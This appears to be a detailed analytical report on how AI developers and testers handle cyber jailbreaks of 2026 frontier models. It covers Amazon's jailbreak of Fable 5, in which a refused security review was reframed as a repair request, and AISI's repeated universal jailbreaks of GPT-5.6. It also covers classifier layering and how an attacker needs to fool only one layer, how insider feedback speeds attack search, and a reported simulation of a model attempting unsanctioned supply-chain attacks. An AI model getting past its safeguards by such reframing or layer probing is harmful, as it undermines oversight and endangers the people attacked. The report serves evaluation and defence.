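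Anthropic wrote the same day that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had seen a report that it believed was behind the order. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities involved as minor and already known.

### What Amazon's researchers found

At the end of June, Anthropic said the report came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic hadn't mentioned this code in its first statement.

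The most detailed account comes from Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of security flaws. Anthropic had sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her. She didn't name the researchers, but her description fits the Amazon report. *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*, The Executive Brief's summary of a podcast, says she later confirmed that it was Amazon's.

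Luta Security's post *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

The planted flaws make this a better test than Anthropic's first description suggested, because a model has to read the code to find a newly planted flaw, whereas it may have seen a published one in training.

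Anthropic's "demonstration" and Moussouris's test scripts may also be the same thing. Programmers often check a repair by writing a script that triggers the flaw and seeing whether the program still fails. The same script demonstrates an attack when it is run against an unrepaired system.

### Safeguard failure or repair work

The safeguards arguably failed, because Fable 5 refused one request and then gave much the same information in response to another. If Anthropic meant to withhold that information, the safeguard shouldn't have depended on how the user described the job, since an attacker can describe it as maintenance.

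The government has said little in public about the technical side. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. The complaint was therefore about Anthropic's response as well as the jailbreak.

Moussouris argues that there was no bypass because Fable 5 was helping with defenders' routine work of finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and no developer can remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at repairing software. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the controls.

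Anthropic mainly argued that an attacker would have gained nothing from the jailbreak. When it gave the same code to other models, several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest, could write the same demonstration.

This is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If Amazon's researchers happened to use easy flaws, any capable model would have found them, and the test couldn't have shown whether the technique also unlocked abilities that other models lack. A better experiment would apply the technique to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 found those flaws too, the jailbreak would be serious even though its first results were harmless. Anthropic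 says the technique exposed no unique abilities, but it doesn't report an experiment of this kind.

Fable 5 became available again the day after the controls ended. Anthropic then published a list of four categories of cyber work it wanted the classifiers to block. "Dual use" means work that both attackers and defenders do.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
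| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until it can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing simple or already identified flaws, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

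Amazon's results seem to fall into three of these categories. Repairing the known flaws was benign, and finding flaws that weaker models could also find was low-risk. But the demonstration looks like exploit writing, which is on the high-risk list. Anthropic makes an exception for finding flaws that other models can find, but not for writing exploits. By Anthropic's own list, Fable 5 arguably gave one answer that it should have withheld. Anthropic calls all of it routine defensive work, which is fair if the code only tested a repair.

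Some people doubted that the dispute was really about safeguards. Senator Mark Warner pointed out that the administration had often weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. Axios, quoted by Willison, cited a source close to the administration's thinking who said the solution might simply be a change of attitude from the company. Outsiders can't check these claims about motive, but the claims make it risky to treat either the order or its withdrawal as a technical judgment.

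Anthropic also objected to the recall, arguing that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could launch anything. That is right if any narrow jailbreak counts, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (AI Frontiers) that researchers have since found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while an "alleged narrow" one was enough to take Fable 5 offline.

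### What changed before the return

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the arrangement a "fragile truce".

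The only new safeguard Anthropic describes is the classifier it trained in June. The company's figure of over 99% applies to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report", and it doesn't report how many attempts it made or whether they included reworded versions of that technique.

Blocked requests go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. Someone who tries Amazon's technique today may therefore get the same help from Opus 4.8. This is consistent with Anthropic's goal of withholding only what Fable 5 can do beyond other models, but if the goal was to stop Anthropic's customers from getting this kind of help, the patch may have achieved very little. Testers could report very different success rates for the same patch depending on whether they record what Fable 5 does or what the user finally receives.

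CAISI, the American testing institute, tried both the old and the new safeguards. The main public account of the test is Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". It doesn't give the number of attempts, the configuration or the result for Amazon's technique. The description covers both sets of safeguards, so it can't show that the patch made a difference.

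CAISI's opinion is harder to weigh because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had sent the order. CAISI therefore had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, but the department had just decided to let the models return, and a favourable test supported that decision. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Officials were evidently satisfied, but Lutnick didn't explain in that statement which test results satisfied them, or whether they based their decision on a test result.

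Anthropic has promised that when someone finds a significant jailbreak, it will notify the government and share the safeguards it builds in response "so they can be independently tested". It will also give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests. This goes further than OpenAI's 2025 list of steps for handling jailbreaks, which didn't include an outside retest. But Anthropic promised the retest to government partners, not to whoever reported the jailbreak, and it didn't promise that anyone would publish the results.

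The patch caused more false alarms for programmers. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that these interrupt routine coding and debugging, which are the daily work of defence. She added that most organisations with the greatest need for help will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expected other American developers to make their filters too sensitive for fear of facing export controls themselves.

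Before the patch, Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, at least in Fable 5, so whether she was right about the fix depends on what counts as one. The patch does seem to have weakened the model for defenders, but it's unclear by how much because Anthropic doesn't publish the increase in false alarms. A programmer who triggers a false alarm still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so the loss is smaller than with a refusal. It matters most on hard problems, where Fable 5 would have been worth using.

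### Why a patch needs an agreed target

To test a patch, someone has to sort the test requests into those the system should block and those it should allow. For Fable 5, people disagreed about the sorting. A hypothetical test shows how much this matters. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests to a patched system and gets these results:

| Request | Number sent | Number blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a simple or known flaw | 40 | 4 |
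| Find a flaw that other models can find | 30 | 24 |
| Write a demonstration exploit for a known flaw | 20 | 19 |
| Find a flaw that no other model can find | 10 | 9 |

The tester can now score the same 100 results under three policies:

| What the system should block | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only flaws that no other model can find | 9 of 10 (90%) | 47 of 90 (52%) |
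| Those flaws and exploits | 28 of 30 (93%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| All flaw-finding and exploits | 52 of 60 (87%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

Someone who holds the first policy would call the patch a disaster for defenders because it blocks more than half of their work. Under the third policy, the false alarms look tolerable, but eight harmful requests got through instead of one. More testing wouldn't settle the argument, because both sides already agree on what the system did.

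A jailbreak that gets only into Anthropic's wide safety margin defeats a safeguard without producing anything Anthropic considers dangerous. Amazon's researchers could accurately report such a bypass and Anthropic could still be right that nothing harmful had come out. The parties would have to decide whether an answer inside the margin counts as a failure before they could verify a patch for it.

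The wording of a request often doesn't show which category it belongs to. An administrator and a thief, for example, may use the same command to copy a database. Anthropic accepts that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation will therefore either help attackers or block defenders. Checking users' identities would help, and Anthropic says it will keep blocking high-risk work until it has better ways to check them.

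A request to repair a program can also be a request to search it for flaws. Anthropic's benign category covers simple or already identified flaws, but a user who submits a whole program may not know what is wrong with it, so the model has to find the flaws before it can fix them. If one turns out to be extremely difficult, the request moves from the benign category to the high-risk one, even though its wording hasn't changed.

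The boundary also moves over time. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. When a competitor releases a better model that can find some of those flaws, Fable 5 is allowed to find them too. An answer that counts as a failure in June could therefore be acceptable in September, even if the prompt and classifier stay the same. A retest needs a dated list of what other models could do, because otherwise the developer could pass just by waiting for competitors to improve.

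### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

Anthropic drafted its severity scale in response to the dispute, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware found strikingly similar to Anthropic's scale. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. Kumari explains that the framework applies to attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so a biology jailbreak would need a different scale.

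The framework scores a jailbreak from zero to three on four properties. The table shows the two ends of each scale.

| Property | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
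| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores and turns the total into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. The Forum stresses that developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies and security practices.

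Two hypothetical jailbreaks illustrate the scoring. The universal one unlocks nearly all of a strong model's ability to find flaws and write malware. Specialists needed months and a great deal of computing power to find it, but a novice could use it. The narrow one, which is available on a public forum, produces a single attack script that criminals can already download elsewhere.

| | Universal jailbreak | Narrow jailbreak |
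|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Simple total | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Simply adding up the scores would put the narrow jailbreak at half the maximum, which is far too high for something that gives attackers no advantage. The cap based on capability gain should keep it at the bottom of the scale. If someone posts the universal jailbreak online, its score for ease of discovery rises from zero to three and its total rises to 12, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

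If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, Amazon's technique would have scored zero for capability gain, and its other scores would hardly have mattered. Someone who suspected that the technique also worked on harder flaws would have given it a two or a three. The framework wouldn't have ended the June dispute, but it would have narrowed it to the capability gain score, and the obvious way to settle that score would have been to test the technique on harder code.

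The baseline for capability gain rises as other models improve. Anthropic's July draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall to zero while the jailbreak still works, so a lower rating doesn't show that it was fixed.

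None of the four scores measures whether the developer has patched the jailbreak or whether anyone has checked the patch. The Forum may cover patches elsewhere in the framework, which it intends partly for teams that develop them. Anthropic's July draft makes an allowance for jailbreaks with no near-term fix, but this concerns how hard the jailbreak is to fix, not whether a fix worked.

Testers could score a jailbreak again after a patch. If the hypothetical universal jailbreak now worked on only one target, its score for scope would fall from three to zero. Its score for ease of deployment would also fall from three to zero if it now needed an expert to steer it. But to justify the new scores, testers would have to complete the kind of retest that AISI couldn't do for GPT-5.5.

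## GPT-5.6 Sol: universal jailbreaks in every round of testing

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-5.5. AISI had more chances to attack OpenAI's repairs to this model. The two teams worked in rounds of attack and repair, as they had in 2025, and AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to the launch.

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI rates all three High, one level below Critical, for cyber and biological risk. OpenAI first released Sol in June as a limited preview for 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web. The preview's system card described OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks but had no section on outside jailbreak testing. AISI's results appeared in the card for the full launch.

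### What AISI found

OpenAI reports the results in one paragraph and mentions "several rounds" of testing without giving a number. AISI often developed its jailbreaks within hours. Some let the model complete long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, without a new jailbreak at every turn. OpenAI's argument about rising costs assumes that an attacker would need one each time. The jailbreaks also "appeared to preserve" the model's abilities on public benchmarks of offensive hacking. OpenAI gives no scores for this, but the claim is easy to believe because OpenAI's own best jailbreak had lowered Sol's CyberGym score by less than one percentage point.

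OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It aims to make them so hard to find that an attacker needs "considerable time and effort". A few hours of expert work is far less than that, although AISI had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have.

By the launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI reported. Four private firms also attacked the safeguards, starting on 3 June, and OpenAI says it mitigated all of their findings before launch. The weaker wording about AISI's jailbreaks may not be significant, or some of the fixes may have been unfinished or only partly successful.

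Each new round of testing let AISI attack the repairs made after the previous round, but no round followed the final repairs. OpenAI promised AISI more testing of the model but gave no date. With GPT-5.5, AISI had tried to check the final repair but received a misconfigured version. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI doesn't report that AISI tried to check the final repairs before launch.

AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that expectation, since it could have described only its repairs.

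### Activation classifiers

The main new safeguard in GPT-5.6 monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. An activation classifier looks for patterns in them that tend to come before harmful content. When it finds one, the system pauses the text going to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the rest of the answer if it is harmful and resumes sending it otherwise.

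This is similar to the linear probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. Both could catch a disguise that fools a text filter, because the disguise may not change what the model computes when it works out the answer.

But the system now blocks a harmful answer only if both the classifier and the separate check catch it, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them. If the classifier flags 90% of harmful answers and the check confirms 90% of those, the system blocks 81%.

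OpenAI runs activation classifiers on Sol and Terra but not on Luna, and only for higher-risk uses. It has to train them separately for each model because the same idea produces different activations in different models. If OpenAI repairs Sol's classifier after a jailbreak, it still has to repair Terra's separately and fix Luna some other way. A successful retest on Sol would therefore be little evidence that the other two models resist the jailbreak.

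The older two-tier monitor remained in place for all three models. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It admits that this hinders legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The tenfold increase is a poor measure of jailbreak resistance because it leaves out successful jailbreaks, which the system doesn't block.

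### 700,000 hours of automated search

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It used several methods, including reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its successes and failures. The search took more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours, which is about 29 days of computing on a thousand Nvidia A100 data-centre chips.

With the best jailbreak from this search, Sol solved 83.0% of CyberGym's tasks when blocking was off. In OpenAI's first campaign with the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%. After OpenAI added more mitigations, the figure fell to zero.

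This is the clearest public example of OpenAI's cycle of reproducing a jailbreak, mitigating it and testing it again. Reproducing the attack gives a baseline rate, and the drop from 10.0% to zero is good evidence that the mitigations stopped this attack. However, OpenAI reports the result only for this attack, which it already knew about when it designed the mitigations.

OpenAI's automated search had passed 700,000 hours by the preview in June, but AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The dates of the rounds aren't public, so some may have come before OpenAI finished acting on the search's results. Even so, the search evidently missed jailbreaks that skilled people could find, much as Anthropic's bounty had missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts later found.

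### A better score without a harder target

GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's cyber policy much more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on difficult cases from real use, scoring 0.981 against 0.928 in OpenAI's test on production data. OpenAI doesn't name the measure in its July card, but in April it published the same 0.928 for GPT-5.5 as policy compliance. If the new score also measures compliance, the error rate fell from 7.2% to 1.9%, which more than reversed the decline in compliance from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

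Sol was about as vulnerable to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results for a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, run on the models without their outer safeguards. GPT-5.5 refused 57.0% of them and Sol 59.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so the low refusal rates overstate the danger in ordinary use. Still, the comparison shows that a model can get much better at handling difficult real requests while staying about as easy to jailbreak.

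The monitor's scores also don't show whether fixes worked. OpenAI's card for the June preview reports that the monitoring system caught 81.6% of cases in the company's hard cyber test set, and the July card reports 80.6%. Between those dates, OpenAI was changing the safeguards in response to outside testers. The changes may well have worked against the jailbreaks they targeted, but the overall score didn't rise. To show that it has fixed a particular jailbreak, a developer has to report results for that jailbreak.

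### One jailbreak and its family

A reported jailbreak is one instance of a family, the set of jailbreaks that work because of the same weakness. A repair can address the whole family, or it can stop the reported instance and leave the rest almost untouched. Similarly, when someone reports a scam email, a spam filter's operator can improve the filter until it recognises the scam in any wording, or block only that exact message.

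The boundaries of a family of attacks aren't sharp. Attacks that look different may exploit the same blind spot in a monitor, and similar ones may depend on different layers, so often nobody knows which attacks belong to the same family until a fix stops some of them and not others.

Rerunning a reported jailbreak tests whether that particular jailbreak has been fixed. A new round of attacks is a better test of whether the fix covers the whole family of related jailbreaks, because testers can start by altering what worked last time. If an altered version soon works, the underlying weakness is probably still there.

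AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. There are two likely explanations. OpenAI's repairs may have stopped individual jailbreaks without closing the families they belonged to, or they may have closed some families while many others remained. AISI's expectation of "similar" jailbreaks points towards the first, though the word comes from OpenAI's summary of AISI's view. Deeper repairs would solve the first problem, but the second calls for a general improvement in the safeguards. Under either explanation, GPT-5.6 probably had another universal jailbreak on launch day.

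The strength of this evidence depends on the number of rounds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AISI has a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a round if earlier repairs fixed only individual jailbreaks, and a 30% chance if they fixed whole families and few other families remain. The first round doesn't help distinguish these cases because it comes before any repair. With three rounds in total, two successes after repairs are about ten times as likely if OpenAI fixed only individual jailbreaks. With five rounds, four such successes are about 100 times as likely. "Several" rounds could mean either three or five.

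The safeguards could also have improved between rounds even though AISI broke them every time. If AISI had needed three hours in the first round and 30 in the last, for example, they would have become much harder to break. OpenAI reported this kind of progress for its biology safeguards in 2025. Its paragraph on GPT-5.6 contains no similar claim, though OpenAI would have had good reason to mention a large increase in difficulty.

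### How much the testers' access matters

AISI could read the monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the policy and saw the classifiers' labels during testing. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of this information. That's a fair point, because knowing which check stopped an attempt, and why, saves time.

A simplified example shows how much time a tester can save by knowing which layer stopped each attempt. Suppose a jailbreak has to pass three layers, and for each layer the attacker has ten possible changes to try, only one of which works. A tester who knows which layer stopped each attempt can deal with the layers one at a time, and will need about 15 attempts on average. Someone who learns only whether the whole attempt worked has to search 1,000 combinations, which will take about 500 attempts on average.

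In this example, the access makes the attack more than 30 times quicker to find, so OpenAI is right that an outsider would need longer than AISI's few hours. But 500 attempts aren't many for an attacker who can automate them. Ordinary users also get some feedback, since they can often tell whether the model refused or something else cut the answer off. AISI's small team has limited time before each launch, while far more attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. Inside information lets the testers find in a few days what would take outsiders months of trial and error.

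Account bans make it harder for an outsider to search for a jailbreak. If OpenAI banned accounts after 20 blocked attempts, 500 attempts would use up about 25 accounts. But a finished jailbreak normally works without the inside information that helped someone find it, so anyone who obtains a copy can skip the search.

The hours AISI spent finding jailbreaks are therefore a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need, but the jailbreaks are still fully valid evidence of whether OpenAI's fixes removed the weakness.

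The same access makes a failed attack more reassuring, because if testers who can see every block and the reason for it still can't get through, an ordinary attacker probably can't either, at least for a while. The four private firms had similar access to GPT-5.6's safeguards, through a connection OpenAI built to mirror the product's behaviour. They found weaknesses, but their next campaign had a different result.

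### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber. A universal jailbreak would therefore unlock much more cyber capability than it had with GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports a good deal of retesting, but there is no widely reported case of an outside tester confirming that the fixes for GPT-5.6 or Astra stopped the reported jailbreaks in the configuration that customers use.

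According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reran known jailbreaks, including ones from earlier testing periods, and then tried systematic variations of established attacks. It judged the cyber results by whether the model produced a working exploit on a benchmark called ExploitBench. Neither the previously reported jailbreaks nor the variations produced an exploit that met its criteria. OpenAI presumably reran AISI's GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, but it doesn't identify the ones it used.

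Because the test counted only working exploits, a jailbreak that got useful advice out of Astra but didn't lead to a complete exploit could still count as blocked. OpenAI also searched for entirely new techniques and found further jailbreaks that drew help with exploit development. It added mitigations for these and was still testing them when it published the card.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra without its monitor was much harder to jailbreak than Sol. It refused 91.5% of the fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, while Sol refused 59.0%. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data. Astra also did better than earlier models in multi-turn tests against attackers quite unlike those in its training. It couldn't have done well simply by learning the attacks it had seen, so these results are better evidence about families of jailbreaks than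 a rerun of old prompts would be.

Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The table compares this testing with the work on GPT-5.6.

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | Over 700,000 GPU hours | About 200,000 in one measured part, counted more narrowly |
| OpenAI's retest of known jailbreaks | Best attack from the search fell from 10.0% to 0% | No qualifying exploits, including from variations |
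| Private firms' access | Monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | Feedback on blocks at different stages |
| Private firms' result | Findings, all mitigated before launch | No qualifying jailbreaks |
| AISI's attacks on the safeguards | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | None reported in the safeguards section |

The private firms' failure to find anything is encouraging, especially since they had attacked OpenAI's systems before and probably still had their best methods. But the result can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6's. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first counted a jailbreak as universal if it drew forbidden answers on several examples, and then tried the attack on longer tasks. For Astra, OpenAI counted a jailbreak as universal only after considering both how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and how much ability the model kept. The firms may also have seen less of the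 monitor's reasoning this time, since OpenAI mentions only feedback on blocking decisions.

OpenAI also does not report that the firms reran old jailbreaks. The firms were looking for attacks that worked, and they used a testing connection that may differ from the public product. If a firm tries an altered version of last summer's attack and it fails, the firm learns something about the repair, but the public learns only that the firm found nothing.

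AISI does not appear in this part of the card. It had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, so it would have been the obvious choice to attack Astra's, and it may have done so privately. SecureBio, an outside group, tested a safeguarded version of Astra with biology requests. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. This test measured the safeguards independently, but it didn't check whether any particular jailbreak had been fixed.

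Astra also introduces a new problem for retesting jailbreaks. When OpenAI considers an account high-risk, it can switch the model to a stricter boundary that refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally allow. An old jailbreak might therefore fail for a tester whose account had collected many blocks but still work from a fresh account. For a retest to be valid, testers would have to record which boundary was in force.

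On 22 September, OpenAI added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They have the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models of the same names, so AISI's findings remain relevant to them. The new models are themselves better at refusing. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber jailbreak prompts and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%. These rates don't establish whether AISI's old jailbreaks work on the new models, but a retest could do so with fairly little effort.

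### GPT-6 Cyber and tests with the safeguards off

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find software flaws and test how attackers could exploit them. Only selected customers can use it through a vetted programme called Daybreak Red. Since the model is meant to write exploits for these customers, an exploit in its output isn't evidence of a jailbreak, and a tester has to check whether the user had permission to attack that target.

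Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested the safeguards in a mock power plant. Its requests progressed from exploring the network to extracting sensitive data and tampering with devices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI then refined the safeguards (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws*, 2026). Neither article mentions Dragos testing the refined version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-6 Cyber, where such a result might appear.

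OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93% of tests, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but the tests measure how often the model strays from its assignment on its own, not whether it resists a jailbreak.

By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested a pre-release Astra with its cyber classifiers off, to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, also covers models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right way to measure capability, but neither test can show whether a fix to the safeguards works.

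The December test used a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building, with no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A universal jailbreak that kept GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities intact would therefore be far more dangerous than the ones AISI found in the summer.

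According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help. OpenAI's description of what AISI tested is fair. The main question is then how strong those safeguards are, which AISI's capability test wasn't designed to measure.

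AISI's future access is uncertain too. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute wouldn't get to test the two companies' new models. OpenAI evidently did give AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it. To check the repairs, AISI would also need the version with the safeguards on, set up as customers receive it, and enough time to try its old jailbreaks and their variants.

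## FAR.AI's comparison: what it means when no jailbreak is found

Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, FAR.AI attacked it through the API that any paying developer can use. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, but FAR.AI found none. It also found none for Claude Fable 5, but it found hundreds for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It published these results on 29 July as the AI Security Leaderboard, a public ranking of companies' safeguards.

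### 1,500 attacks on each model

FAR.AI built its attacks by combining 67 basic techniques, most of them publicly documented. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work. FAR.AI tested every model against the same 1,500 attacks, whereas developers usually compare a new model only with their own previous one.

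Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests to test the attacks, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. Half were technical requests with no stated purpose, and half were openly harmful. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. Within a domain, an attack had to work on at least four of eight requests, then at least 12 of 24 new ones, and finally at least 54 of all 72, the 75% FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak. The first stage probably discarded few good attacks, since one that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it.

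| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimate) |

An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. Many of the 448 are probably variations on a few ideas, because FAR.AI counts each combination separately. The difference between the models is still far too large to be luck. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal.

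A different test gave a similar ranking. In August, the network security company F5 (2026) put Fable 5 at the top of its index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Such rankings go out of date quickly, though. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, in third place.

A model with no universal jailbreaks can still give harmful answers. FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 72 cyber requests. The table would also omit an attack that worked on half of a domain's requests.

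FAR.AI's counts are less certain because it used an AI model to judge whether each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough harmful detail. When its staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and 23.6% of the successful ones as failures. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal.

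All the successful attacks in that check were on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the model before Grok 4.5. The staff also read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successes. The check therefore can't show how often the grader would miss a successful attack on a well-defended model.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol held here

FAR.AI sent each attack as a chat message, sometimes followed by scripted messages that did not depend on the model's answers. This tested multi-turn attacks only in a very limited way. The test included no agentic tasks, whereas some of AISI's jailbreaks used long ones.

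FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how an attempt fails and changes the next one. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that adaptive attacks can be much more powerful but cost more to run. One of the methods FAR.AI excluded was the automated attack AISI reported in February 2026.

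Cisco found that leaving out adaptive attacks can change models' ranking as well as their scores. More than half of the models it tested had a gap of at least 15 percentage points between their single-turn and multi-turn results, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Gray Swan's December tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. FAR.AI's fixed scripts could barely apply that kind of pressure.

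AISI's experts also had inside access to the safeguards, and FAR.AI didn't. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. AISI often needed only hours for GPT-5.6, and its access probably explains much of the difference.

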